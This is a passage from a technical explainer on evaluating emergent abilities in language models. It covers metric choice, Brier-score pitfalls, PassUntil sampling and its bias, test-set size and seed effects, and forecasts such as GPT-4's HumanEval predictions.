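| Probabilities of the wrong options | 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.20, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.15, 0.03, 0.02 |
| Log-likelihood of the correct option | −3.5 | −2.5 | −1.2 |
| Correct option's share | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
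| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.45 | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| Multiple-choice grade | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The log-likelihood of the correct option improves at every size. But the medium model gives one wrong option much more probability than the small model did, so the correct option's share falls, the Brier score gets worse and the grade drops to 0. Even a perfect forecast of the correct option's probability would not be enough to predict the grade without a forecast for that wrong option.

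To find out how common this is, the researchers tested five model families (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For every question, they calculated the correlation between each score and training compute within a family. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise together perfectly.

On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the correlation between log-likelihood and compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Undoing the logarithm does not change the order of the models, so rank correlations stayed the same. After renormalisation, only about 40% of the questions were still above 0.75. Using the Brier score changed little, and accuracy lowered the correlations again. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. Under each of three standard correlation measures, the predicted order of the metrics held in at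 least 82% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic.

Renormalisation makes performance harder to predict because it brings in the probabilities of the wrong options. For a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Suppose the correct option has a probability of 0.4. If the other three have 0.2 each, the model answers correctly, but if one of them has 0.6, it answers incorrectly. On several benchmarks, the probabilities of both correct and incorrect options tended to rise as compute increased. This suggests that fitting a separate trend for each wrong option on each question could be a possible remedy. The researchers leave open whether such trends would extend reliably to larger models.

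In 2023, three of the same researchers argued that a continuous metric makes performance smooth and predictable. These results qualify that argument. The Brier score can remove a sharp jump from a graph and still be hard to forecast, because it depends on the same shares as accuracy.

Each series in the study contains only 6 to 13 checkpoints (saved versions of a model), and four of the six series listed in the appendix follow one model through training. Those four are therefore better evidence about longer training than about differences between small and large models. The correlations also put accuracy at a slight disadvantage. If only the last of eight checkpoints gets a question right, the score never moves in the wrong direction, but its rank correlation with compute is just 0.58, because a score of 0 or 1 cannot follow a gradual trend closely. This problem does not affect the fall from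 90% to 40%, since both scores are continuous at that point.

A correlation for single questions is also weak evidence about the average over a benchmark. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve directly to average accuracy and training compute. On ARC Challenge, its predictions for models with up to 6.7 times as much compute were off by about 0.7 percentage points on average. They fitted the curve only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, so the result does not cover a jump from chance level.

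According to the 2024 paper, fluctuations on wrong options do not "average out". That is true of a systematic shift, such as larger models tending to put more probability on one wrong answer, which lowers accuracy however many questions the benchmark has. But irregularities that differ from question to question partly cancel in an average, which is probably why the average can be predictable when results on many individual questions are not.

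### How a Brier score can improve without knowledge

Suppose a model has no idea which of four options is correct. It picks one at random and gives it a probability of 1. A quarter of the time it is right and scores 0. Otherwise it scores 2, because there is a gap of 1 on the option it chose and another gap of 1 on the correct one. Its expected Brier score is

¼ × 0 + ¾ × 2 = 1.5

Now suppose that a larger model knows just as little but gives each option a probability of 0.25. Its score on every question is

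(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

The Brier score has halved, and neither model knows anything. (Some software uses only the correct option or divides by the number of options, which changes these values. With two options, the version here gives twice the values in the earlier two-option example.)

Between these extremes, a guessing model's expected score is 0.5 plus the sum of its squared option probabilities. A model that puts 0.7 on one option and 0.1 on each of the others has an expected score of 1.02. If the models in a family guessed steadily less confidently with scale, their scores would improve smoothly from 1.5 towards 0.75 while their accuracy stayed at 25%. If accuracy then jumped at the largest size, the smooth curve would look like evidence that the ability had been growing all along.

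The Brier score can also fail to show what a model knows. A model that is always fully confident and gets half the questions right scores 1.0, which is worse than the 0.75 for a uniform guess. It would need to get 62.5% of the questions right to match the uniform guess.

A graph of Brier scores on four-option questions should therefore mark the 0.75 line. Guessing can score below 0.75 only by luck, so an average clearly below the line shows some knowledge. When a model scores above the line, the researcher can separate its knowledge from its confidence by fitting one scaling factor for that model on separate questions, so that its confidence matches its success rate as closely as possible, and then computing the Brier score on the test questions.

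### Whether a smooth proxy explains the jump

Many people who study emergence object that the smooth score is not the one that matters. Hu and colleagues disagree with the claim that nonlinear metrics cause emergence, arguing that switching metrics does not explain why exact match suddenly rises. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei gives the example of 15 + 23, where the user wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei thinks that giving it partial credit is unhelpful and that any way of doing so would be arbitrary.

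Edit distance supports his point about arbitrariness. If the correct answer is 40,000, edit distance rates 90,000 as closer than 39,999 because it has one wrong digit instead of five, even though it is off by 50,000 instead of one.

Barak's essay *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares a language model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump rises gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Barak accepts that many abrupt curves become gradual under another metric, but does not conclude that all emergent abilities are a mirage. Many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require a series of correct steps, and one mistake can ruin the rest. The steps may be unknown until someone has solved the task. A researcher could then forecast a model's loss accurately without being able to tell which new tasks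 it will solve.

Defenders of exact match can reply that edit distance helps to explain why exact match rises steeply but does not make the rise less important to a user. If a model goes from failing at a dangerous task to completing it, the consequences are the same whether the underlying improvement was sudden or gradual.

Gradual improvement in a proxy metric can serve as a warning only if someone knows how to translate the proxy into the target metric. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the 2023 paper does not explain which metrics will jump or when, so in that sense the abilities remain unpredictable. Wei agrees that a smooth substitute would be very valuable if it could predict exact match, but in his 2023 post he said he had seen no substantial evidence that one could.

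Hu and colleagues later found that the loss on a single question does not determine a model's chance of solving it. A loss of 1.0, for instance, does not correspond to any fixed accuracy. But by sampling each question many times, they measured success rates finely enough to fit a relationship between loss and success across questions. They used it to improve their predictions for hard questions that small models almost never solved. Their largest model had only 2.4 billion parameters, so the result shows that loss can be translated into success rates but does not establish that this works at the scale of current models.

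A proxy is also unnecessary for some forecasts. Krajewski and colleagues predicted accuracy better by fitting it directly against compute than by predicting a proxy and converting it to accuracy, because the two-step method adds the errors of both steps. A proxy is most useful when the target metric is still at zero or at chance, so there is no curve to extend.

The target metric should be the study's main outcome. The study should report any proxy alongside it, with a formula, written down in advance, that converts the proxy into a predicted target score. When an answer has only one acceptable form, the formula can convert each log-likelihood to a probability and average the probabilities. Without such a formula, a smooth proxy curve is still evidence about the cause of a jump, but it can't be used to predict the target score.

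### Choosing a smooth metric after the fact

Another objection is that the argument about free choice also applies to the people who made it. With enough transformations to choose from, anyone who has seen the results can turn a jump into a straight line. The designers of most benchmarks chose accuracy or exact match before they had seen how scores changed with scale. If somebody later picks edit distance for arithmetic and another metric for the next task, each because it gives a smooth curve, the smoothness is no more a discovery than a jump picked from hundreds of graphs. Such a curve also doesn't predict anything, because it gives no way to tell which metric will give a smooth curve on an untested task.

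This criticism is stronger against some metrics than others. The Brier score was already among the BIG-Bench metrics when Schaeffer and colleagues applied it to LaMDA, and statisticians had used it for decades to judge forecasts. Partial credit is also familiar, since teachers often give it. Token edit distance is easier to question, because the researchers added it themselves to a task where they already knew that exact-match scores jumped. However, they chose it because it should respond almost linearly to errors, a reason that did not depend on the results.

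*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* gives an idea of how much better a proxy can look when researchers are free to choose it. Patel and colleagues gave each model a worked solution by an expert, rather than scoring the model's own answers. They recorded how well the model predicted each token of the solution, for instance whether the expert's token was among its top choices. They combined ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens to get 80 proxies, then used these to rank 18 models on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming.

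When the researchers chose the single best proxy using all the results, its ranking had an average correlation of 0.62 with the true one. When they chose it using four benchmarks and a random 60% of the models, then tested it on the other two benchmarks, the correlation was 0.54. For the best combination of three proxies, it fell from 0.88 to 0.78. Some loss was to be expected, since there are 82,160 ways to choose three proxies from 80. Most of the correlation remained on benchmarks that were not used to choose the proxies, which is good evidence that the proxies contain real information.

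Researchers can answer the objection that they chose a metric to fit the curve by naming the proxy metric before seeing the scores, using it for every task of the same kind, and reporting the results whether or not they are smooth. They have then made a prediction that can fail. If edit distance shows steady progress on the next ten arithmetic tasks and in the next three model families, the objection is no longer persuasive.

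The prediction can fail, because a continuous metric does not always give a smooth curve. Wei points to a task in which models write English in phonetic symbols, where the cross-entropy loss has a large kink. *Emergent abilities and grokking* describes parity experiments in which a network learns whether the number of 1s in certain positions of its input is odd or even. The network's error and loss both dropped abruptly, and gradual progress was visible only in its weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, says that the metric explains some reported cases but that sharp transitions also appear in continuous metrics, citing Du and colleagues among others.

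Choosing the metrics in advance does not protect against every artifact. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends separating questions by difficulty, varying the prompt and removing the solved examples from it, and treats a claim as stronger if it survives these checks. But each check multiplies the number of curves. Three metrics, three levels of difficulty and four prompts produce 36 curves, so researchers have to state in the plan which of them will be used to test the prediction.

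### When the full set is not available

Companies that offer models only through a web interface often don't reveal token probabilities. Without them, a researcher can't compute log-likelihoods or Brier scores and has to rely on the written answers. Exact match and edit distance still work, and repeated sampling can estimate the chance of success on each question, though this takes many more queries. A researcher should not compare open models scored by log-likelihood with closed models scored by exact match, because a difference between the two groups could then come from the metric.

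Some interfaces give probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens. This is a particular problem for small models, which often rank the correct token too low for it to be included. If the researcher leaves out the questions with missing values, the remaining questions are those on which the small model did best, and its average will look too good. It is safer to treat the score as unavailable for that model.

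Tasks with many valid answers are hard to measure even when all the probabilities are available. Two correct programs may share almost no lines. The log-likelihood of one reference program measures how likely the model is to write that particular program, so it could fall as larger models come to prefer a different style, even while more of their programs work. Krajewski and colleagues note that it is not obvious how to choose a proxy for code that has to pass tests. The share of tests passed is one candidate, but it need not change in proportion to the number of mistakes, because a single bug can make every test fail and an almost empty program can pass a few. Partial credit for agents that carry out long tasks has the same problem.

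Edit distance is of little use for scoring written reasoning, because two correct proofs can differ in almost every sentence, and a proof with one wrong sign may be a single edit away from a correct one. If the task ends in a short answer, the researcher can apply edit distance to that answer alone. The score then doesn't measure the reasoning, and it can be misleading when an early mistake changes the entire result.

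Researchers can also measure progress on reasoning tasks using the probabilities a model assigns to the text of an expert's solution. In the study by Patel and colleagues, a learned combination of 80 proxies ranked models on unseen benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for the models' loss on general web text. The expert can be a person or a closed model, since the method needs only the text of the solution, but researchers need access to the probabilities of the model under test. The method also favours models that reason in the same style as the expert. The 18 models came from six families with different kinds of training, so the result shows that the proxies can rank models, but not that they change smoothly with size within one family.

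## How many test items, samples, model sizes and training runs are enough

Even with the right metrics, a researcher who measures too little can find a jump where the model family improves gradually. A short test may record zero for a model that sometimes succeeds. Sampling one answer per question records a pass or a fail instead of the model's probability of success. A wide gap between two model sizes makes gradual improvement look sudden, and a single training run at each size may give an unusually good or bad result.

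### Test items

Under the formula p^L, a model that gets each of five tokens right with probability 0.3 has an exact-match rate of 0.00243, or about one correct answer in 400. The chance that it gets all of n questions wrong is

(1 − 0.00243)^n

With 100 questions, that chance is 0.78. A 95% chance of at least one correct answer requires

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.00243) ≈ 1,230

questions. As a rule of thumb, divide 3 by the rate.

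The usual 95% error bar extends 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n) on either side of the observed score s, where n is the number of test items. It has zero width when the score is zero, even though the model's true accuracy could be higher. For small tests, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval instead, in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. When a model gets no answers right, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval is 3.84/(n + 3.84).

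| Questions, all answered wrongly | Usual 95% interval | Upper end of Wilson interval | Chance of this result if the true rate is 0.00243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 to 0 | 16% | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0 to 0 | 3.7% | 0.78 |
| 500 | 0 to 0 | 0.8% | 0.30 |
| 1,230 | 0 to 0 | 0.3% | 0.05 |

A researcher who claims that smaller models lack an ability should state the rate below which the ability counts as absent, and use enough questions to bring the upper limit of the confidence interval below that rate. The usual interval is too narrow even when the true rate is not close to zero. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

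Measuring a low rate precisely takes far more questions than detecting it. With 1,230 questions, the model above gives three correct answers on average, and the standard error is 58% of the rate itself. Reducing the standard error to 20% of the rate takes about 10,000 questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues define resolution as one divided by the number of test questions. That is the smallest step by which the score can change, but the smallest difference a test can reliably detect is usually larger. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each model has to answer about

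n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

questions. Telling 2% from 5% takes about 590 questions, and telling 25% from 30%, as on a four-option test where the smaller model guesses, takes about 1,250. The Python library *evalci* (2026) does this calculation, and can also run a simulation for the common case in which both models answer the same questions.

These numbers are correct only if the questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to miss several questions at once. Miller (2024) found in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that accounting for this made the standard error about three times as large, so the test was only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions. Arithmetic problems generated from one template, or one question translated into ten languages, can have the same effect.

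### Samples per item

Many evaluations take one answer per question, often the most probable one. Like the multiple-choice grade, a grade based on the most probable answer hides gradual progress until the correct answer ranks first. Sampling many answers from the model would reveal that progress, but nobody knows in advance how many samples a hard question needs.

PassUntil, which Hu and colleagues proposed in 2023, randomly samples a model's answers to each question until r of them pass a check, so the number of samples is not fixed in advance. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and limited attempts per question to 10,000 for code and 100,000 for other tasks. They call the method's resolution "theoretically infinite", since measuring a success rate as low as one in a million only requires more attempts.

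Measuring a low success rate takes many attempts. The number of attempts K needed to get r correct answers averages r divided by the true success rate, so at a rate of 1 in 10,000, r = 2 takes about 20,000 answers per question. A test of 164 questions would then need about 3.3 million answers. If each answer includes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, testing a single model takes about 33 billion tokens.

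The estimate is also biased. For r = 1 and a true rate p, the mean of 1/K is

p ln(1/p) / (1 − p)

At p = 0.0001, this is about nine times the true rate. The excess comes from runs that happen to succeed early. One run in 10,000 succeeds at the first attempt and records a rate of 100%, which adds 0.0001 to the mean, as much as the entire true rate. Success at the second attempt adds half that amount, success at the third adds a third, and so on. With r = 2, the estimate r/K is about twice the true rate when rates are this low. The paper correctly calls r/K a maximum-likelihood estimate, the rate that makes the observed result most probable, but such an estimate need not be right on average.

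If a researcher samples a question until the r-th success, which comes on attempt K, then (r − 1)/(K − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the success rate for r of at least 2. If the researcher reaches the limit of n attempts with s successes, fewer than r, the corresponding estimate is s/n. These estimates can be imprecise. With r = 2 and a rate of 1 in 10,000, the standard deviation of the estimate for one question is 2.9 times the rate, compared with 0.7 times the rate for a fixed 20,000 attempts. Stopping early mainly saves attempts on easy questions, which is useful when rates differ by a factor of a thousand within one test.

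### The scaling law behind PassUntil

Hu and colleagues derive a formula for the success rate from the scaling law for loss. They assume that the loss on token i of the correct answer is cᵢN^(−a), where N is the number of parameters. This means that every token improves at the same speed a, and that a large enough model would make no errors. Converting the losses to probabilities and multiplying them, as for p^L, gives the success rate

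exp(−cN^(−a)), where c is the sum of the cᵢ

OpenAI used a similar formula for GPT-4. Taking the logarithm of the success rate, changing the sign and taking the logarithm again gives log c − a log N, which is a straight line in log N. If a is 0.3, for example, models with 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters might have success rates of 0.01%, 1%, 10% and 32%. If each model answered 100 questions once, the scores would typically be about 0, 1, 10 and 32, which look like the start of an emergent ability, even though the true rates lie on a straight line on the transformed scale.

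If all questions had these rates and the researcher used r = 1, PassUntil's bias would make this line 11% to 19% steeper but leave it nearly straight.

To test the formula, the researchers trained two series of models, one on code and one on a mixture of code and text, each with seven sizes from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to the six smaller models and predicted the success rate of the largest. In one version, they fitted a single curve to the average over all questions. In the other, they fitted a curve to each question and averaged the predictions, because success rates rise at very different speeds on different questions. On one programming problem, the success rate rose from 0.4% to 80% between the smallest and the sixth model, while on another it was zero for the three smallest and reached only 0.8%.

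| Task and training data | Measured rate at 2.4 billion | Error with one curve | Error with a curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), code | 5.99% | +9.3% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval, code and text | 4.28% | +21% | +2.9% |
| Date Understanding, code and text | 0.35% | +9.0% | +1.7% |
| Emoji Movie, code and text | 0.26% | −8.7% | +19% |

The table gives errors as percentages of the measured success rate. In absolute terms, all are smaller than one percentage point of accuracy. Emoji Movie, a BIG-Bench task reputed to show emergence, asks which film a row of emojis describes. If the 2.4-billion-parameter model answered each of the 41 test questions once, it would get them all wrong about 90% of the time, yet the formula predicted its success rate to within a fifth of the measured rate.

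The 0.05% prediction error in the abstract is the best of the eight results, and partly luck. The rates printed for the two programming problems are all multiples of 1/1,600, which suggests that the researchers drew 1,600 answers for each of those problems instead of stopping after one or two successes. Even so, sampling error in the measured average could be as much as 0.8% of its value, many times larger than the 0.05% prediction error. The largest model was also only 1.6 times the size of the next largest, so the forecast extrapolated only a short distance.

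### Accelerated emergence

Hu and colleagues also tested eight BIG-Bench tasks that ask a model to pick up an odd rule from four examples, such as writing a date with exclamation marks between its parts. The formula failed on five of them. The transformed success rate bent away from the straight line, and the success rate rose faster with model size than the formula predicts, which the researchers call accelerated emergence. On the other three tasks, one or both of the smallest models failed all 100,000 attempts at every question, so there were too few points to judge the shape of the curve.

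Multi-step reasoning is a common explanation for sudden jumps, but it would provably bend the line in the opposite direction. If success requires several steps and each follows the formula at its own speed, the easy steps drive the early gains and the hardest step then slows progress. Progress speeds up if a model has several internal mechanisms that can each solve the task, because one that improves quickly from a poor start eventually overtakes the others. A version with two mechanisms fitted the curves better than the straight line.

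That fit is weak evidence for the explanation, because the two-mechanism model has four adjustable numbers, compared with two for the line, and each curve has at most seven points. Each task had only 20 questions. Hu and colleagues call their validation of the hypothesis superficial, and they fitted all of these curves after the fact. Still, the five tasks suggest that finer measurement may not make every ability predictable. With enough samples the flat part of the curve disappeared, but a forecast from the small models would still have been too low.

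### Why PassUntil fails where guessing succeeds

A model that guesses at random needs four attempts on average to get a four-option question right, whatever its size. Suppose a model can solve one question in 1,000 and guesses on the rest. If the questions are open and guessing never works, about 3,000 of them give a 95% chance of at least one success. If they have four options, the model's accuracy is 25.075%, and it takes about 2.6 million questions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that from 25%. Sampling more answers to the same questions can't replace adding new ones, because a model that can solve none of them may still choose B more often than the other options.

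Hu and colleagues limit the method to tasks on which guessing essentially never succeeds. Accidental passes can also be a problem on open questions when pass rates are very low. Their emoji test accepted any output that contained the film's title, so a model could pass by accident if the film was called *It*. They removed nine of the 50 questions because the titles were common words. A researcher looking for pass rates near 1 in 100,000 should read a sample of the passing answers from the smallest models, since a few accidental passes can make up the entire score.

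### Model sizes

Schaeffer and colleagues say that testing too few large models is one cause of apparent emergence. To see how a gap between tested model sizes can create an apparent jump, suppose the true success rate is exp(−5/√N), with N in billions of parameters. The four GPT-3 sizes they tested are in bold.

| Parameters (billions) | **0.35** | **1.3** | **6.7** | 13 | 30 | 70 | **175** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
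| Success rate | **0.02%** | **1.2%** | **14%** | 25% | 40% | 55% | **69%** |

The last step is 54 percentage points with only the four sizes in bold, but no step exceeds 15 points with all seven. Better tests of the four models would not help, because the missing information is about models that nobody tested.

If two neighbouring model sizes differ by a factor of 26, a researcher can tell that an ability appears somewhere between them, but not whether it appears suddenly. To claim that performance rises within a doubling of size, a researcher needs models no more than a factor of two apart around the rise. Hu and colleagues spaced their sizes more closely towards the top, from a factor of 3.0 between the two smallest to 1.6 between the two largest. They also scaled width and depth by a fixed recipe and trained every model on 20 tokens per parameter. Without these controls, a jump between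 two sizes could come from a change in design or in the amount of training.

### Training runs

Two models with the same design and data can differ, because training starts from random parameter values and usually presents the data in random order. A number called the seed determines both. Most scaling studies train one model per size, so they cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of the seed.

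Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from 200 seeds at each of many sizes. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit ones. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed, with few in between. As the models grew, the most common score jumped from low to high. Underneath, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, and so did the average score. (One change was abrupt. With two layers almost no run succeeded, while with three layers a successful cluster appeared.)

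An invented example shows how often a single run per size would mislead. Suppose models of five increasing sizes have a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% chance of learning a task, and score 80% if they learn it and 0 if they do not. The average score rises in a straight line from 8% to 72%. A researcher who trains one model per size has a 57% chance of seeing scores that stay at 0 and then jump once to 80%, and a 41% chance of seeing a larger model fail after a smaller one has succeeded.

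The average can also mislead. At the middle size it is 40%, but no model scores 40%. Someone about to train one model wants to know that it has an even chance of learning the task, and how well it will perform if it succeeds. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend separate predictions for the probability of success and the performance of a successful run. In their counting experiments, the average fell and then rose as models grew wider, while the score of the successful runs rose throughout.

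The two clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous metric, the largest loss on any token of the answer, so exact match did not create the clusters. This limits how much of emergence the choice of metric can explain, because a single run can jump from one cluster to the other under either metric.

The evidence from language models is less direct. Training a large model 80 times was too expensive, so the researchers randomised the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, then trained them further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the 80 smaller models split into a group near zero and a group at 25% or more. All the larger models scored around 25% or higher. Random guessing gives a score of 25% on MMLU, so the main difference between the groups was whether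 a model had learned to answer in the required format. Randomising two layers of one trained model also does not show how much 80 complete training runs would differ.

On broad benchmarks, seeds seem to matter less. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was similar across seeds, except for two runs at the largest size whose loss had spiked during training. But every model was near chance on four of the eight benchmarks, so agreement between seeds there is weak evidence that seeds don't matter. Pairs of runs agreed only moderately on individual answers, even when their averages matched.

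Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used the same 50 runs but tested narrow skills, such as continuing a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned the repetition task, but all ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. In the runs that learned it, the probability of the correct token rose abruptly. The timing of the rise varied between runs, but it came earlier on average in larger models. The researchers then copied the attention patterns, which determine what earlier text a model draws on, from just after the rise into the version saved just before it. This recovered most of the gain, which is good evidence that something inside the model changed quickly.

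The two studies are compatible. A broad benchmark averages over many skills, so a run's chance weakness in one may be offset by chance strength in another. An emergence claim usually concerns one narrow skill, for which a single run is least reliable. We don't know whether the same holds for models a thousand times larger, because nobody has published dozens of training runs at that size.

### Dividing a fixed budget

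Items are usually the cheapest remedy. For one trained model, the variance of the average score is

(A + B/K)/n

where n is the number of questions, K is now a fixed number of answers to each, A is the variance of the success rate between questions, and B is the average variance between answers to the same question. In Miller's worked example, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes A 1/12 and B 1/6. Four answers per question then halve the variance, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. If the budget is 1,200 answers, one answer to each of 1,200 questions gives a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, and four answers to each of 300 questions give 2.0. A computer can generate arithmetic problems for almost nothing, so K should be 1.

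When experts have to write the questions, it is worth collecting more answers per question. If a new question costs as much as q answers, the best K is √(qB/A). With the values above and q = 50, K is ten. Whatever K is, the researcher should average the answers to each question before calculating the standard error, because treating ten answers to one question as ten questions makes the result look too certain.

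Drawing several answers per question helps even more when two models are compared on the same questions. Models of similar ability tend to do badly on the same questions, so much of the variation between questions cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that most of the remaining noise came from sampling answers. On HumanEval, a typical pair of models had to differ by 11 percentage points for significance if the researcher ignored the pairing and drew one answer per question. Either pairing the questions or averaging several answers to each reduced that to 8 points, and doing both reduced it to between 2 and 4. Wang drew these conclusions mainly from models with similar scores, so the gain may be smaller for models on either side of a jump in scores.

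Adding test items or sampled answers does not reduce the uncertainty from gaps between model sizes or from random seeds. A researcher using existing models can spend the whole budget on items and samples, but should limit the claim to those models. A researcher training new models should first cover the range of sizes with one run each, then add sizes where the score rises, and only then repeat runs on both sides of the steepest step.

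Repeated training runs are more feasible with smaller models. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, training compute grows with the square of model size, so a model half as large needs a quarter of the compute. With the compute for five runs at the larger size, a researcher can train four models of each size, or three large and eight small. If every large model learned the task and no small one did, we could ask how likely that split would be if size made no difference. The chance of the successes all falling on the large models would be 1 in 70 with four of each size, 1 in 165 with three large and eight small, and 1 in 2 with only one of each.

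## Predicting a larger model's score from smaller models

Testing whether an ability is unpredictable requires a forecast made in advance, and OpenAI made some early ones for its language model GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI registered predictions before training ended, using only information it had before training began.

### The predictions for GPT-4

The predictions concerned HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems in Python. OpenAI measured how often smaller models wrote a program that passed a problem's tests, which is the pass rate. None of these models had used more than a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. OpenAI then fitted the law

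−(mean of log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where C is training compute, α and k are positive constants, and the mean is taken over a group of problems. PassUntil's formula has the same shape, with parameters in place of compute.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well the smaller models had done on them. It published a graph for only the third-easiest group, where GPT-4 scored very close to the prediction. It says the predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate, the main exception being the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

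A correct forecast across a factor of 1,000 in compute is impressive, but outsiders can't check it because OpenAI did not make the record public. Its report gives no numerical predictions or errors for the six groups, and OpenAI withholds GPT-4's size and training compute. The report includes a graph for only one of the six groups, and OpenAI doesn't explain why it chose that one.

The choice of problems also limits what the forecast can show about emergence. OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once, because the logarithm of a pass rate of zero is undefined. The forecast is good evidence that low but measurable pass rates can be extrapolated, but it provides no evidence about problems that small models never solve, which are the ones emergence claims are usually about.

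A mean log pass rate differs from a benchmark score because it averages the logarithms of the pass rates instead of the rates themselves. The GPT-4 Technical Report gives no prediction for GPT-4's score on HumanEval as a whole, which was 67%.

OpenAI also reports a task on which extrapolation would have failed. In Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking, in cases where the bet turned out well or badly by luck. Accuracy had fallen with scale in earlier models, so a curve fitted to the smaller models would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

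OpenAI wrote that it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before training later large models, and that it hoped other developers would do the same. If it registers them privately, as it did for GPT-4, outsiders can't check the predictions or whether the company has kept to its plan.

### A worked extrapolation

OpenAI's law is simple enough to apply by hand. Suppose a model trained with compute C solves a problem in 1 attempt out of 10,000, and a model trained with 4C solves it in 1 out of 100. The negative natural logarithms of these rates are 9.21 and 4.61. Quadrupling the compute halves the negative logarithm, so k is 0.5, and under the law each further quadrupling halves it again. The predicted values are 2.30 at 16C and 1.15 at 64C, which correspond to pass rates of 0.10 and 0.32.

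The table shows what happens to the forecast if one of the two measured rates is wrong by a factor of two.

| Rate at C | Rate at 4C | Forecast at 16C | Forecast at 64C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| 0.00005 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

An error at 4C changes the forecast more than an equal error at C. If x₁ and x₂ are the negative logarithms of the rates at C and 4C, the forecast at 64C is exp(−x₂³/x₁²), and x₂ has the larger exponent. A researcher with a limited sampling budget should therefore make sure the rate at 4C is precise.

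To turn the forecast into an interval, the researcher needs the number of passes and attempts for each model. Suppose the smaller model passed 10 times in 100,000 attempts and the larger one 100 times in 10,000. A computer can draw thousands of pairs of true rates that are compatible with these counts, apply the law to each pair, and report the middle 95% of the results. In this example, the interval at 64C is about 25% to 38%. The researcher could register "between 25% and 38%, with a best guess of 32%".

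That interval is too narrow because it doesn't account for error in the law itself. Another common choice is a logistic curve, which is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Fitted to the same two points, it predicts a pass rate of 50% at 16C and 99% at 64C. More samples from the two small models can't show which curve is right, since both curves fit the two measured rates exactly. Testing one model at 16C probably could, because the law predicts 10% there and the logistic curve predicts 50%.

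### Two steps, through the loss on the task

Several later methods try to predict the benchmark score itself. One of them first predicts the loss on the correct answers, then uses that loss to predict the score. For *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia, Liu and colleagues trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four lengths of training for each size. They used the ladder to predict the accuracy of two much larger models from the OLMo 2 family, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

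The first step predicts the task loss, which is the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other five letters are constants fitted to the ladder. The second step converts the loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. The researchers fitted this curve using about 1,400 checkpoints saved while the ladder models were training.

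Training the whole ladder of small models took about 3% of the compute used for the 7-billion-parameter model and 1% of that used for the 13-billion-parameter model. These two target models used roughly 80 and 200 times as much training compute as the largest model in the ladder. On eight multiple-choice benchmarks, the average error was 3.8 percentage points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger one. The error varied widely between benchmarks. On MMLU both forecasts were within 0.6 points, but on ARC Challenge they were 10 and 11 points too low.

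A two-step forecast can also look better than it is. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that the researchers left out of the main results because it was noisy, the predicted loss was off by 11.4% and the conversion to accuracy by 4.3%. But the final prediction was off by only 1.8%, probably because the errors partly cancelled. A registered two-step forecast should therefore state the predicted loss as well as the predicted score, so that readers can check each step.

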